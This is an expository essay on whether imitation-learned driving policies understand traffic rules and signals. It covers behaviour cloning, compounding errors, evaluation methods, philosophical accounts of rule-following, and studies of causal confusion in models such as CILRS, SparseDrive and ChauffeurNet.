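# Whether imitation learning from large datasets yields understanding of traffic rules and signals

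## What imitation learning is, and what it would mean to understand a red light

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act like a demonstrator, using records of the situations the demonstrator faced and what they did. Engineers use it for tasks that people do easily but can't write down how they do, and driving is one of the oldest examples. A car with cameras and a logging computer can record demonstrations all day at little cost. Training on these records produces a policy, which is a function that takes an observation (camera images, speed, perhaps a route) and returns an action (steering and braking, or a path for the next few seconds). When a single network handles every step from sensor data to a planned path or the controls, engineers call it an end-to-end driving model.

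Nobody has to program the traffic code into a system that learns by imitation. Its training records contain many cars stopping at red lights, and a network that copies them well will mostly stop at red lights too. This doesn't settle whether the network has learned what a red light means or only what usually accompanies stopping. That question is partly about engineering and partly an old one in philosophy, and people can easily misunderstand each other if they don't discuss both parts.

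### Copying what drivers did

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem. Each training example pairs what the sensors recorded at some moment with what the driver did at that moment. A neural network, called the policy, receives the observation and outputs an action, and a loss function measures how far that action is from the driver's. Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss is as small as the optimiser can make it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the goal as finding the policy π that minimises the average of ℓ(s, π), where ℓ is the loss and the situations s come from the expert's own driving. Much of the trouble with behaviour cloning comes from using only the expert's situations.

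A toy example shows how little imitation learning requires. The dataset contains four recorded moments of cars approaching a junction. In two of them the light is red, and the drivers brake at 3 and 2 metres per second squared. In the other two the light is green, and one driver holds a steady speed while the other accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. The policy has two parameters, b and w, and predicts acceleration as b + w × r, where r is 1 for red and 0 for green. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded acceleration.

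With b and w both at zero, the policy always predicts zero, and the average loss is (9 + 4 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 3.5. The best values are b = 0.5 and w = −3, which give +0.5 at green and −2.5 at red. Every prediction is then off by 0.5, so the average loss is 0.25. It can't go lower because drivers facing the same light responded differently. A real network has millions or billions of weights and takes in images instead of a single r, but training also sets its weights by reducing an average loss.

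The fitted w = −3 is a fact about four drivers: at red they accelerated by 3 less than at green. Crossing traffic, fines and the highway code appear nowhere in the calculation. Nor does the loss favour sensible actions over typical ones. Suppose that at an amber light one driver brakes at 3 and another accelerates at 1. The squared loss is smallest at −1, a gentle braking that neither driver chose and that could bring the car into the junction late and slow. (Many driving models avoid this particular trap by outputting several candidate paths instead of one average.)

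### Straying from the recorded path

The classic early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, the 1989 paper that introduced the system, describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a smaller image from a laser range finder, and one unit for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Of its outputs, 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. None controlled speed, so the network could not have stopped the van at a light.

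Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction, so it did not yet copy a human driver. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train the network on real images while a person drove, but he realized it would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

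A follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, switched to human driving as training data, which created a real problem. A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the camera never records the view from the edge, and the log never contains the steering that leads back from it. Sooner or later the network drifts a little and has to act on an image unlike any in its training set. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations met in use differ from those in the training data.

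Pomerleau's repair was to manufacture the missing views. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 extra copies, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off, and a simple steering model worked out which direction would bring it back to where the driver had been heading. With that, about five minutes of watching a person drive sufficed, and the van could run at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. (On one dirt road the network came to rely on a ditch at the roadside more than on the road, an early case of an imitator learning the wrong cue.)

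The repair works because the right action can be calculated from geometry, even though the human driver never demonstrated it. Gaps involving traffic rules are harder to repair this way. If careful drivers never end up two metres past the stop line on red with a lorry coming from the left, the log contains no example of what to do there, and rotating an image won't reveal the right action.

The damage from small errors can grow with the square of the number of decisions in a drive. Let T be that number, and let ε be the chance that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's in situations of the kind the expert meets. Let each bad step add at most 1 to the drive's penalty. If errors stayed separate, the cloned policy's penalty would exceed the expert's by roughly Tε. But suppose one error puts the car somewhere the training data never covered, and everything it does from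 then on is wrong. An error can come at any of the T steps, and on average half the drive still lies ahead, so the extra penalty is about T²ε/2. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound of the same form in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showing that the cloned policy's expected penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 decisions. With one error in 10,000 decisions, separate errors would add 0.06 bad steps, while the ceiling is 36. Over a ten-minute drive, separate errors would add 0.6 bad steps, but the ceiling rises a hundredfold, to 3,600 of the 6,000 steps.

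This bound is an upper limit, and most drives stay far below it. Ross and colleagues note that on some problems a cloned policy's cost does grow with the square of T, so the bound can't be tightened in general. They also show that if an expert who took over after a wrong action would be back on course within a few steps, cost grows only in proportion to T for a policy that rarely errs in the situations its own actions lead to. Lane keeping usually allows such a recovery, but entering a junction against the light may not, since no later action can undo a collision.

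More recent theoretical results differ for discrete and continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that, when actions are discrete choices, a different loss function can remove the error's harmful dependence on the length of the task. But steering and braking are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems with such actions, the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. Even infinitely long demonstrations don't help on those problems. The proofs rely on constructed worst cases and don't establish how closely real driving resembles them, but they rule out a general guarantee that longer recordings of good driving will fix the problem.

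Ross and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with these answers added to the training data. The cycle then repeats. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still uses a variant of this method.

### Replaying a drive and driving it

Tests of a driving model also differ in whether the model faces the expert's situations or those its own actions lead to. In open-loop evaluation, a program feeds the model recorded scenes and compares the path it outputs with the path the human drove. The usual score is displacement error, the distance in metres between the two. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator or on the road, and its actions affect what it sees next. Open-loop testing is easy to run and repeat, but *Post-Training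 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, because the model's actions don't affect the scenes it is shown.

Averaging is at least as misleading for traffic signals. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 clips, ten of which show a driver stopping at a red light. The first model is off by 0.3 metres on the other 990 clips but drives through all ten red lights, missing the human's path by 15 metres each time. Its average error is about 0.45 metres. The second model stops at every light but is off by 0.5 metres on every clip, so its displacement error is worse than that of the model that ran ten red lights.

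A model can also score well without attending to the light. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used public set of recorded drives, reward a model for extrapolating the car's current motion. If the recording begins when the human has already started to brake for a red light, a model can predict the stop by continuing the braking, and its score might hardly change if the signal were missing from the image.

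Open-loop scores sometimes put models in the right order. *DriveE2E* (2025) evaluated five end-to-end models in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. VAD had the smallest average displacement error, 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47 per cent. The same model came last in both tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results for NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that scores a planned path on collisions, progress and other qualities, and for Bench2Drive, where models drive 220 difficult routes in a simulator. Across the eight models with complete figures, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical order. That is high, but eight models is a small sample, and some pairs still swapped places. Earlier work had found no reliable correlation for plain displacement error.

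*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the structure of the tests. Open-loop tests use situations the human expert encountered instead of those the policy would encounter itself, penalize good alternatives to what the expert did, and typically don't register rule violations. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into motion.

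Closed-loop driving is clearly the better evidence of how well a car drives, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the model understands a particular rule. In the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive comparison, cautious models lost closed-loop points through timeouts and penalties for slow driving, and progress along the route correlated much more strongly with closed-loop success (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). An overall driving score combines so many things that it can hide how well a model understands signals. Red lights therefore have to be tested specifically, after deciding what it would mean to understand one.

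### A sign that traffic will stop, or a reason to stop

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a traffic light to explain what a rule is. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines an observer who has watched a busy street for some time and concluded that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. For this observer, red is a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. For the drivers, the light is a signal to stop and therefore a reason to stop, and they judge their own driving and other people's by that standard. Hart calls the observer's point of view external and the drivers' internal. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) illustrates the internal view with a stop sign, which means "stop", not that a driver who fails to stop might get a fine.

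Behaviour cloning trains a system to produce what Hart's observer has, a good estimate of what drivers will do when the light is red. Unlike the observer, the system then acts on its prediction, so the car brakes when the system predicts that a driver would brake there.

Hart concedes that an observer who merely tracked the regularities in a group's behaviour, including the hostile reactions when people break them, could predict that behaviour fairly well and might live among the group without unpleasant consequences. A company that runs driverless cars might settle for that. But on Hart's account, the observer cannot describe what he sees as a rule. He can describe it only in terms of regularities and probabilities, so when a driver runs a red light, he sees a failed prediction, whereas the other drivers see someone who did wrong.

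Hart also describes people who reject the rules and stop only because they expect trouble if they don't. Such a person doesn't share the internal point of view, yet he may know what a red light requires. The internal view therefore combines knowing what the rule requires with accepting it as one's own standard. It is strange, and perhaps meaningless, to ask whether a car accepts the highway code, but we can usefully ask whether its behaviour follows the code or only what drivers tend to do. These differ when, for example, most drivers roll slowly past a stop sign, because a car that drives by accurately predicting what drivers do will roll past it too.

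The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that someone produces by following it, with the rule in mind. A clock that strikes on the hour fits a rule, and we can call it right or wrong, but it doesn't follow one. Sellars placed a third kind between these, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. It shows a pattern because training encouraged what fit the pattern and weeded out the rest. A small child's first correct sentences are an example. The parents know the rules of the language and use them to correct the child, but the child can't yet consult a rule, because that would already require language.

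That middle category fits a cloned driving policy well. The policy stops at red because human drivers followed a rule and training passed on the pattern. Training also passed on whatever the drivers did when they ignored the rule. Sellars thought pattern-governed behaviour was real and that every rule-follower begins with it, but he also thought there was a further stage.

Building on Sellars, Robert Brandom considers in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The parrot may be as reliable as any human. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees may be just as reliable, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting or not rusting. In Brandom's view, the parrot lacks the concept of red because it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from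 "That's scarlet". Grasping a concept means knowing what follows from it and what it follows from, so nobody can have just one concept. A driver who understands a red light knows that it excludes a green one for the same lane, that crossing traffic may now be moving, and that a police officer's signal can override it. A system that only brakes at red circles knows none of this, and so is in the same position as the parrot.

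The obvious reply is that this list contains only abilities. Brandom himself describes grasping a concept as practical mastery, a kind of know-how, and Sellars compared knowing a language to knowing how to dance or play bridge. If understanding is know-how, then a system with all of the know-how understands, and anyone who asks for a further ingredient is asking for something nobody could ever find. We already treat people this way. A driving examiner watches what the candidate does at a red light, and perhaps asks a question or two, but she never checks for an inner grasp of it.

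The reply is strong against anyone who thinks understanding is an inner feeling that accompanies correct braking. It is weaker against Brandom, whose account of understanding includes the abilities to make claims and give reasons for them. A policy that outputs only a path does neither, so on a strict reading of Brandom it doesn't understand traffic rules, however well it drives. Someone who holds the abilities view can answer that this is too strict, since a careful driver who could never explain the rules still obviously knows them. The disagreement is then about which abilities count, which is progress for the case of driving because at least some of the candidates are easy to observe.

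### Four tests

Each test creates a situation where a system that has learned only what usually accompanies stopping would probably behave differently from one that has learned what the signal requires.

The intervention test changes only the signal and checks whether the behaviour changes as the rule requires. If a car is first in line at a red light at an empty junction, and the light is edited to green with every other pixel unchanged, the car should go. If the light is changed back to red as the car approaches, early enough for it to brake, it should stop. The junction has to be empty because a car behind a stationary one should stay put under either colour, so its behaviour couldn't show whether the policy responds to the light. A policy fails the test if it was braking because of something that often accompanies red lights, such as the brake lights of other cars. Researchers call this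 causal confusion.

A system can pass that test and still respond to only one form of the signal. The new-form test presents a familiar instruction in a new form, such as a police officer's raised hand or a stop sign held up by a road worker. People understand these to mean the same as a red light, but the pixels are very different, so a policy that has learned to brake for red discs over a junction won't necessarily brake for a raised hand.

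The context test instead presents the familiar form where it carries no instruction. Suppose a truck on the motorway is carrying traffic lights to a building site, and one of them is visible from behind. Drivers shouldn't brake for it, and doing so at motorway speed would be dangerous. A driver ignores the light because she knows that a signal controls a particular place and that this one isn't controlling any.

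The exception test uses a case where the usual rule doesn't apply: the light is red, but an officer in the junction is waving traffic through, so the right action is to drive on carefully. To pass, the system has to rank the two signals as well as recognise them. A policy that has learned the officer and the light as separate triggers for separate actions may stall, or obey whichever is larger in the image. Passing this test is the closest that driving behaviour alone comes to meeting Brandom's demand that a concept stand in the right relations to other concepts.

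A pass is weaker evidence of understanding the more often the training data contained the same situation. Any large enough collection of driving includes officers waving cars through red lights, so a model could pass that test by copying those examples. The tester therefore needs to know roughly what was in the data, or to invent cases too odd to have been in it. The test should also run in closed loop wherever possible, because a car that stops is stronger evidence than a path that bends slightly towards stopping in a replayed clip. One success proves little, since a policy that always drives on would pass the tests with the truck and the waving officer and fail the one with the raised hand. Detecting such a simple habit takes the whole set of tests, with variations.

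Passing all four tests does not settle the philosophical question of whether a system understands red lights. Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities will say that a system with a broad and stable record of passes does understand them, or understands them well enough that any remaining doubt is about what "understand" means. Hart's observer could object that he would pass too, if he had watched long enough and chose to drive the way he predicts others would. A follower of Brandom will want the car to give a reason. More driving tests can't refute any of these positions. A failure is easier to interpret. If the system detected the signal and had time and room to respond, it hasn't learned the part of the rule that the test called for.

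## How an imitator can learn the wrong cue

When a driver stops at a red light, the car in front has often stopped too, her own car has been slowing for several seconds, and pedestrians may have started to cross. She stops only because of the light, but a network trained by behaviour cloning can lower its loss by using any cue that predicts the stop. Relying on the wrong cue in this way is called causal confusion, and a network may drive well for a long time before anyone notices it.

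### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but a mask hides the dashboard from one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian.

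Open-loop evaluation doesn't reveal this fault, even on recordings not used in training, because a human was driving in those too, so the light and the braking still occur together. The connection breaks only when the network itself drives. Because of this distribution shift, a network with more information can drive worse than one with less.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard illustration on five simpler tasks: MountainCar (rocking a small car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert program by trial and error, then trained two clones on recordings of it. Only one clone was also given the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Experts tend to repeat their last action, so the previous action had the same role as the brake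 light in the illustration.

Clones that were not shown the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones that were shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than the other clone, but played worse. That rules out ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on training data and badly on held-out data.

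The same pattern had appeared earlier in driving. Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, but the one without it drove 86 per cent farther and had about half as many collisions (3.4 against 6.5, with wide variation). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result fits their explanation well, although the comparison didn't show which cue the network with the record was using.

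### Ten thousand approaches to a junction

At a junction, an imitator can learn to respond to the car in front instead of the traffic light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset contains 10,000 approaches to a junction, half at red and half at green, and that the driver always obeys the light. In 99 per cent of the approaches, the car ahead is braking if the light is red and not braking if it is green.

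| Light | Car ahead braking? | Approaches | Driver | Policy using only the light | Policy using only the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 4,950 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Green | No | 4,950 | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Red | No | 50 | Stops | Stops | Goes |
| Green | Yes | 50 | Goes | Goes | Stops |

(In the last row, the car ahead is turning off and leaves room to pass.)

If each wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the average loss is 0 for a policy that uses the light, 0.01 for one that uses the car ahead, and 0.5 for one that always goes. A network that learns only about the car ahead therefore gets 98 per cent of the possible improvement over always going. The car's brake lights are also large and close, while the traffic light may be a few pixels wide. If junctions make up 2 per cent of the training examples, the 100 approaches that distinguish the first two policies are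 spread among 500,000 examples, and the difference in average loss is only 0.0002. A slight improvement in lane keeping could easily lower the loss by more.

The difference on the road is much larger. The policy that uses the car ahead as its cue runs every red light where no car is braking in front of it. That happens at 50 of the 5,000 red lights in the recorded traffic, or 1 per cent, but on empty streets at night it could happen at nearly all of them.

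The two cues sometimes conflict in this dataset, though rarely, so more data helps. Ten times as many approaches would include about 1,000 informative ones, which are harder for a network to memorise than 100. But the wrong policy's average loss would still be 0.01, because the informative cases would make up the same share. Engineers can raise that share by giving rare cases more weight. If each of the original 100 counts ten times, the wrong policy's average loss rises to 1,000/10,900, or about 0.09.

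Now suppose the cues agree in all 10,000 approaches. Both policies then have a loss of zero, and would still have one after a million more approaches of the same kind. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data can't determine which explanation is right. Which cue the network learns to use will depend on its design, its random starting weights and which cue is easier to extract from the image. Determining which cue is right requires something the recordings lack, such as drives on empty roads, an experiment, or a label giving the state of the light.

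The dashboard light is a case of extreme scarcity, although it looks like non-identifiability. When a driver first presses the brake, the light in the latest image is still off. If she brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the light is off in about one of those thirty images. This would explain why some of the clones recovered when they had many more demonstrations.

Expanding a fleet of recording cars usually adds both more driving and more varied driving. If two cues have always appeared together in the recordings, only the added variety can help an imitator learn which one to follow.

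### Finding the cause by experiment

Statistical methods can fail to pick out the real causes of an expert's actions from recordings. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, where the expert's action depended on two of the three variables and the third was the previous action. They measured how much information each variable carried about the next action. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action carried 0.65. The usual next step is to check how much each variable adds once the previous moment is known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, so the method would have ruled out all of them as causes. The previous moment already determined the present one, so the real causes had almost nothing to add.

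They used experiments to solve this problem, in two stages. First they described each observation as a list of n separate features and trained a single network while hiding random subsets of them. A string of n zeros and ones, called a mask, marked which features the network could use. The trained network therefore contained a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible masks. With the two cues at the junction, there would be four policies: one using the light, one using the car ahead, one using both and one using neither.

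The second stage finds the right mask. In one version, the program runs policies with different masks, records each policy's total reward, and fits a linear model of how much each feature adds to the reward. It then tries the promising masks more often. In the other version, it collects situations where the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do, and scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. This is like asking a driver what to do at a red light with no car ahead.

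On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions of the method found the true causes. The version that runs the policies needed only tens of attempts, whereas a rival method that learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 on Hopper. In the Atari games, asking the expert didn't work, but running the policies helped a great deal. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy performed as well as a clone that had never seen the misleading symbol. The method needs features that correspond to separate things in the world, and its results got worse when the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables together.

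This is hard to apply to red lights. A car can't run real red lights to find out which mask is wrong, so the trials would have to take place in a simulator. The reward would also have to penalize breaking the rule. If it only counted arriving without a crash, then in a town with no other traffic, a policy that ignored every light would score as well as one that obeyed them all. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their solution only in simple artificial settings.

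### Red lights in a simulated town

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) looked for causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that had full access to the simulation's state and always obeyed the traffic rules. They recorded 100 hours of its driving and trained a model called CILRS, which received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". They tested the model in the same town and in a second town with unfamiliar weather.

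An appendix reports how often several models crossed a traffic light on red when there was no other traffic:

| Model | Training data | Same town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL, an earlier model | No examples of stopping at red | 83% | 82% |
| Same design as CIL, retrained | New recordings, with stops at red | 71% | 81% |
| CILRS | 10 hours of the new recordings | 47% | 64% |
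| CILRS | 100 hours of the new recordings | 27% | 78% |

(One sentence in the appendix describes these as crossings on green, but the table's caption and the discussion make clear that they are violations.)

Ten times as much data cut violations from 47 to 27 per cent in the familiar town but raised them from 64 to 78 per cent in the unfamiliar one. The demonstrator never ran a red light, so the clone can't have copied the fault from it. A more likely explanation is that all 100 hours came from a single town with 2.9 kilometres of road. The additional hours showed the same lights against the same buildings, so the network could improve by learning what those junctions looked like. The table doesn't include the variation between training runs, which was large elsewhere in the study, so the rise from 64 to 78 per cent is less certain than it looks.

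The main driving score was the share of routes completed, and a violation didn't end a route unless it led to a crash. With 10 hours of data, CILRS completed 97 per cent of its routes through the empty familiar town even though it ran almost half the red lights.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that a car would stop and then never start again, which they called the inertia problem. CILRS received the car's speed as an input, and in the recordings a stationary car was almost always still stationary a moment later. The simulator recorded ten frames a second, so a 30-second wait at a light gives about 300 examples of standing still and only one or a few of setting off. A network can predict nearly all of these correctly by learning that a car at zero speed shouldn't accelerate, but it will then stay stopped when the light turns green.

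Overall, cars got stuck more often when the network was trained on more data. On the empty streets of the new town in new weather, the share of routes that ran out of time rose from 4 per cent with 10 hours of training data to 42 per cent with 100. In the new town with familiar weather, however, it fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Most of the best results came from models trained on only 10 hours. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image made it more likely to pick up visual information such as the state of the light and the free space ahead. This reduced the problem, but some cars still got stuck.

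Two CILRS models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds drove differently. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. We'd expect this if several policies fit the training data almost equally well, though random variation in training could produce it for other reasons.

### Copying the last action

Even without a speed reading, a driving model can learn to copy the driver's previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem. The model often needs several recent images, because a single image can't show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. But those images also show how the car has been moving, so the network can infer what the driver just did. Repeating that action is nearly always a good prediction of what the driver will do next.

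Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, measured how often a model could nearly match the recorded action in Codevilla's data by repeating the previous one. In 69 per cent of the steps, the action barely changed (the squared difference was below 0.001, on controls running from −1 to 1). Earlier remedies included hiding past motion at random during training, as was done for the driving model ChauffeurNet, and giving extra weight to moments when the action changed unexpectedly.

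Chuang and colleagues addressed this by dividing the network into two parts. The first part receives the recent images and predicts only the change in the action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, where aₜ is the current action and aₜ₋₁ the previous one. The right answer is zero if a driver keeps braking steadily, and a large positive number if she releases the brake because the light has turned green. The previous action isn't enough to predict which will happen, so the first part has to detect things that make drivers change what they are doing. The second part receives only the current image and the features the first part extracts, and it predicts the full action. Training doesn't use the second part's errors to adjust the first part, because that could bring back the shortcut.

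They then took moments when the car was moving and the model had correctly chosen to keep going, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The road ahead was the same, so the car should have kept going. An ordinary clone that used past images switched to stopping in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for the method that gave extra weight to unexpected changes and 16 per cent for the new method.

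The gains carried over to traffic lights. In dense traffic, the ordinary clone passed through junctions on green 31 per cent of the time, the reweighting method 42 per cent and the new method 66 per cent. A car that ignored the lights would still pass some of them on green, so the ordinary clone may have barely responded to them. The experiment didn't change the light while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading the light and how much from no longer repeating the last action.

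### After the copycat problem

The models in these experiments were small and drove in a simulator, so their violation rates are not good estimates for cars on the road today. But the stronger models that followed also learned wrong cues.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a wrong cue in the leading CARLA models of the time. These models received their route as a list of points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. When a car strayed from its lane, it steered straight towards the next point. If the point was close, this brought the car back into its lane, which explains much of the models' success. A version with route points completed 84 per cent of its routes on average, while a version that received only commands such as "turn right" completed 56 per cent. But if the next point was beyond a bend, the car could cut the corner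 into oncoming traffic. A wrong cue can therefore raise a model's score, so engineers have little reason to look for it.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat the dashboard light as a case of a hidden common cause, in which a hazard on the road makes the driver brake and so also turns on the light. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the learner away from the wrong cues. Engineers also change the training data. When training PLUTO and PlanTF, two planners that learn by imitation, they sometimes remove the vehicle in front or hide the car's own motion. In the junction example, removing the vehicle in front would add the cases the original data lacks, where the light is red and no car is braking ahead.

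The most direct recent evidence about a modern driving model comes from *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audited SparseDrive, a publicly available end-to-end model, without retraining it. SparseDrive keeps an internal list of the road users it has detected. The researchers erased one road user at a time, reran the planning stage, and measured how much the planned path changed. They did this about 4,000 times, on 81 moments from the nuScenes recordings. Separately, they used each road user's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the car.

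On average, erasing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as much as erasing an irrelevant one, so the planner was mostly responding to the right things. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each scene changed the plan about as much as an average relevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that causal confusion in a strong planner is real but limited. The second comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it sets the largest of dozens of irrelevant effects in a scene against an average relevant effect. An object outside the car's path may also carry useful information, such as a line of stationary cars in the next lane that suggests someone is crossing.

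When the researchers hid the road users they had flagged as misleading, the average displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as evidence that displacement error barely reflects which cues a model relies on. That reading is reasonable, but the increase could also mean that some of the hidden road users were helping the model predict the human's path.

The researchers also built artificial scenes to show why an audit needs information from outside the training data. They deliberately made a simple planner brake for billboards only in sunshine and for mailboxes in all conditions. A statistical test for cues whose influence varied with the conditions found only 20 per cent of the false cues. It could detect the billboards but not the mailboxes, whose influence was the same everywhere, which is another case of non-identifiability. A score that also used the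 physical estimate of relevance found 89 per cent, although the researchers had designed the scenes around much the same idea of relevance.

The audit covered road users but not traffic lights, and its physical standard for relevance wouldn't work for lights. A traffic light never moves and won't hit the car, so the audit's formula would class it as irrelevant, and a model that braked for a red light would appear to be responding to the wrong cue. A red light is relevant because of the traffic code, so an audit of how a model responds to lights would have to base its standard on the code.

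## ChauffeurNet and 30 million driving examples

In 2018, researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, deleted stop signs from the input of a driving network to see whether it would still stop. The network, ChauffeurNet, had learned from about 60 days of recorded human driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that the network stopped when the sign was present and drove on when it was missing. This is good early evidence that an imitator can learn to respond to a traffic sign rather than to something that usually accompanies it. But ChauffeurNet never had to recognise real signs or traffic lights, because other software had already done that.

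### A drawing of the road

ChauffeurNet received a drawing of the scene from above instead of camera images. A separate perception system used lasers and cameras to detect what was around the car, and a program then made the drawing. It covered 80 by 80 metres, with 64 metres ahead of the car, and each pixel stood for 20 centimetres.

One layer of the drawing showed lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs. Others showed the speed limit, the planned route and the car's own outline. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appeared as plain boxes, with their positions over the past second. A trail of dots marked the car's own positions over the past eight seconds.

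The program showed the state of traffic lights by colouring the centre line of each lane a shade of grey. It used the brightest shade for red, a middle shade for yellow and a darker one for both green and unknown states.

From these inputs, the network predicted the car's position, heading and speed every 0.2 seconds for the next two seconds. It marked each predicted point on an internal image before predicting the next. A conventional controller converted the finished path into steering and acceleration.

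### Why 30 million examples were not enough

The paper's abstract gives the size of the dataset as 30 million examples, while its data section gives approximately 26 million. Each example is a single moment, so one situation can supply many of them. Sixty days of driving contain about 5.2 million seconds, so 26 million examples works out at about five per second. At that rate, a ten-second approach to a stop sign supplies 50 examples that all show the same sign, junction and driver.

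The researchers left out motorway driving and long periods when the car was stationary. They don't say whether they removed the stationary periods to avoid the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found, but removing them may have helped.

Plain imitation of these recordings was enough for the model to handle ordinary signals. Bansal and colleagues tested every version of their model in 20 simulated scenarios each for stop signs, red lights and lane following, and all of them, including the simplest, worked well. But the simplest version hit parked cars or got stuck behind them, and it couldn't get back on course after leaving the middle of the lane on a bend. The claim that 30 million examples "are still not enough" therefore applies to driving as a whole, and isn't evidence that the network couldn't learn to stop at red lights.

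The cause was distribution shift, since Waymo's drivers didn't climb kerbs or nearly hit parked cars in order to record the recovery. (Waymo returned to the effect of dataset size in a scaling study in 2025.)

### Hiding the past and inventing mistakes

Even the simplest version, M0, included one change to ordinary behaviour cloning. In half of the training examples, the program erased the trail of past positions and left only the current one, to prevent the copycat problem. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that stops at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, and so never stops when it drives itself. Without the trail, the network has to use other parts of the drawing to determine when to stop.

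This remedy for causal confusion has a drawback, because the trail also shows the car's speed. In one example without the trail, the network's prediction of how far along the lane to place the first point was very uncertain.

Bansal and colleagues don't report closed-loop results for a version that always kept the trail, so their tests can't show how much erasing it helped. Later studies of other models do make that comparison. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that planners given the car's past motion scored better in open-loop tests than planners without it, but much worse in closed-loop tests. In *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024), a traffic simulation model did better on every measure when it trained with half of the past paths hidden and then ran without any.

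Hiding the past may help only in imitation learning. *CarPlanner* (2025) found that it improved a planner trained by imitation but harmed one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The problem persists, and *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes end-to-end models that tend to "drive by inertia".

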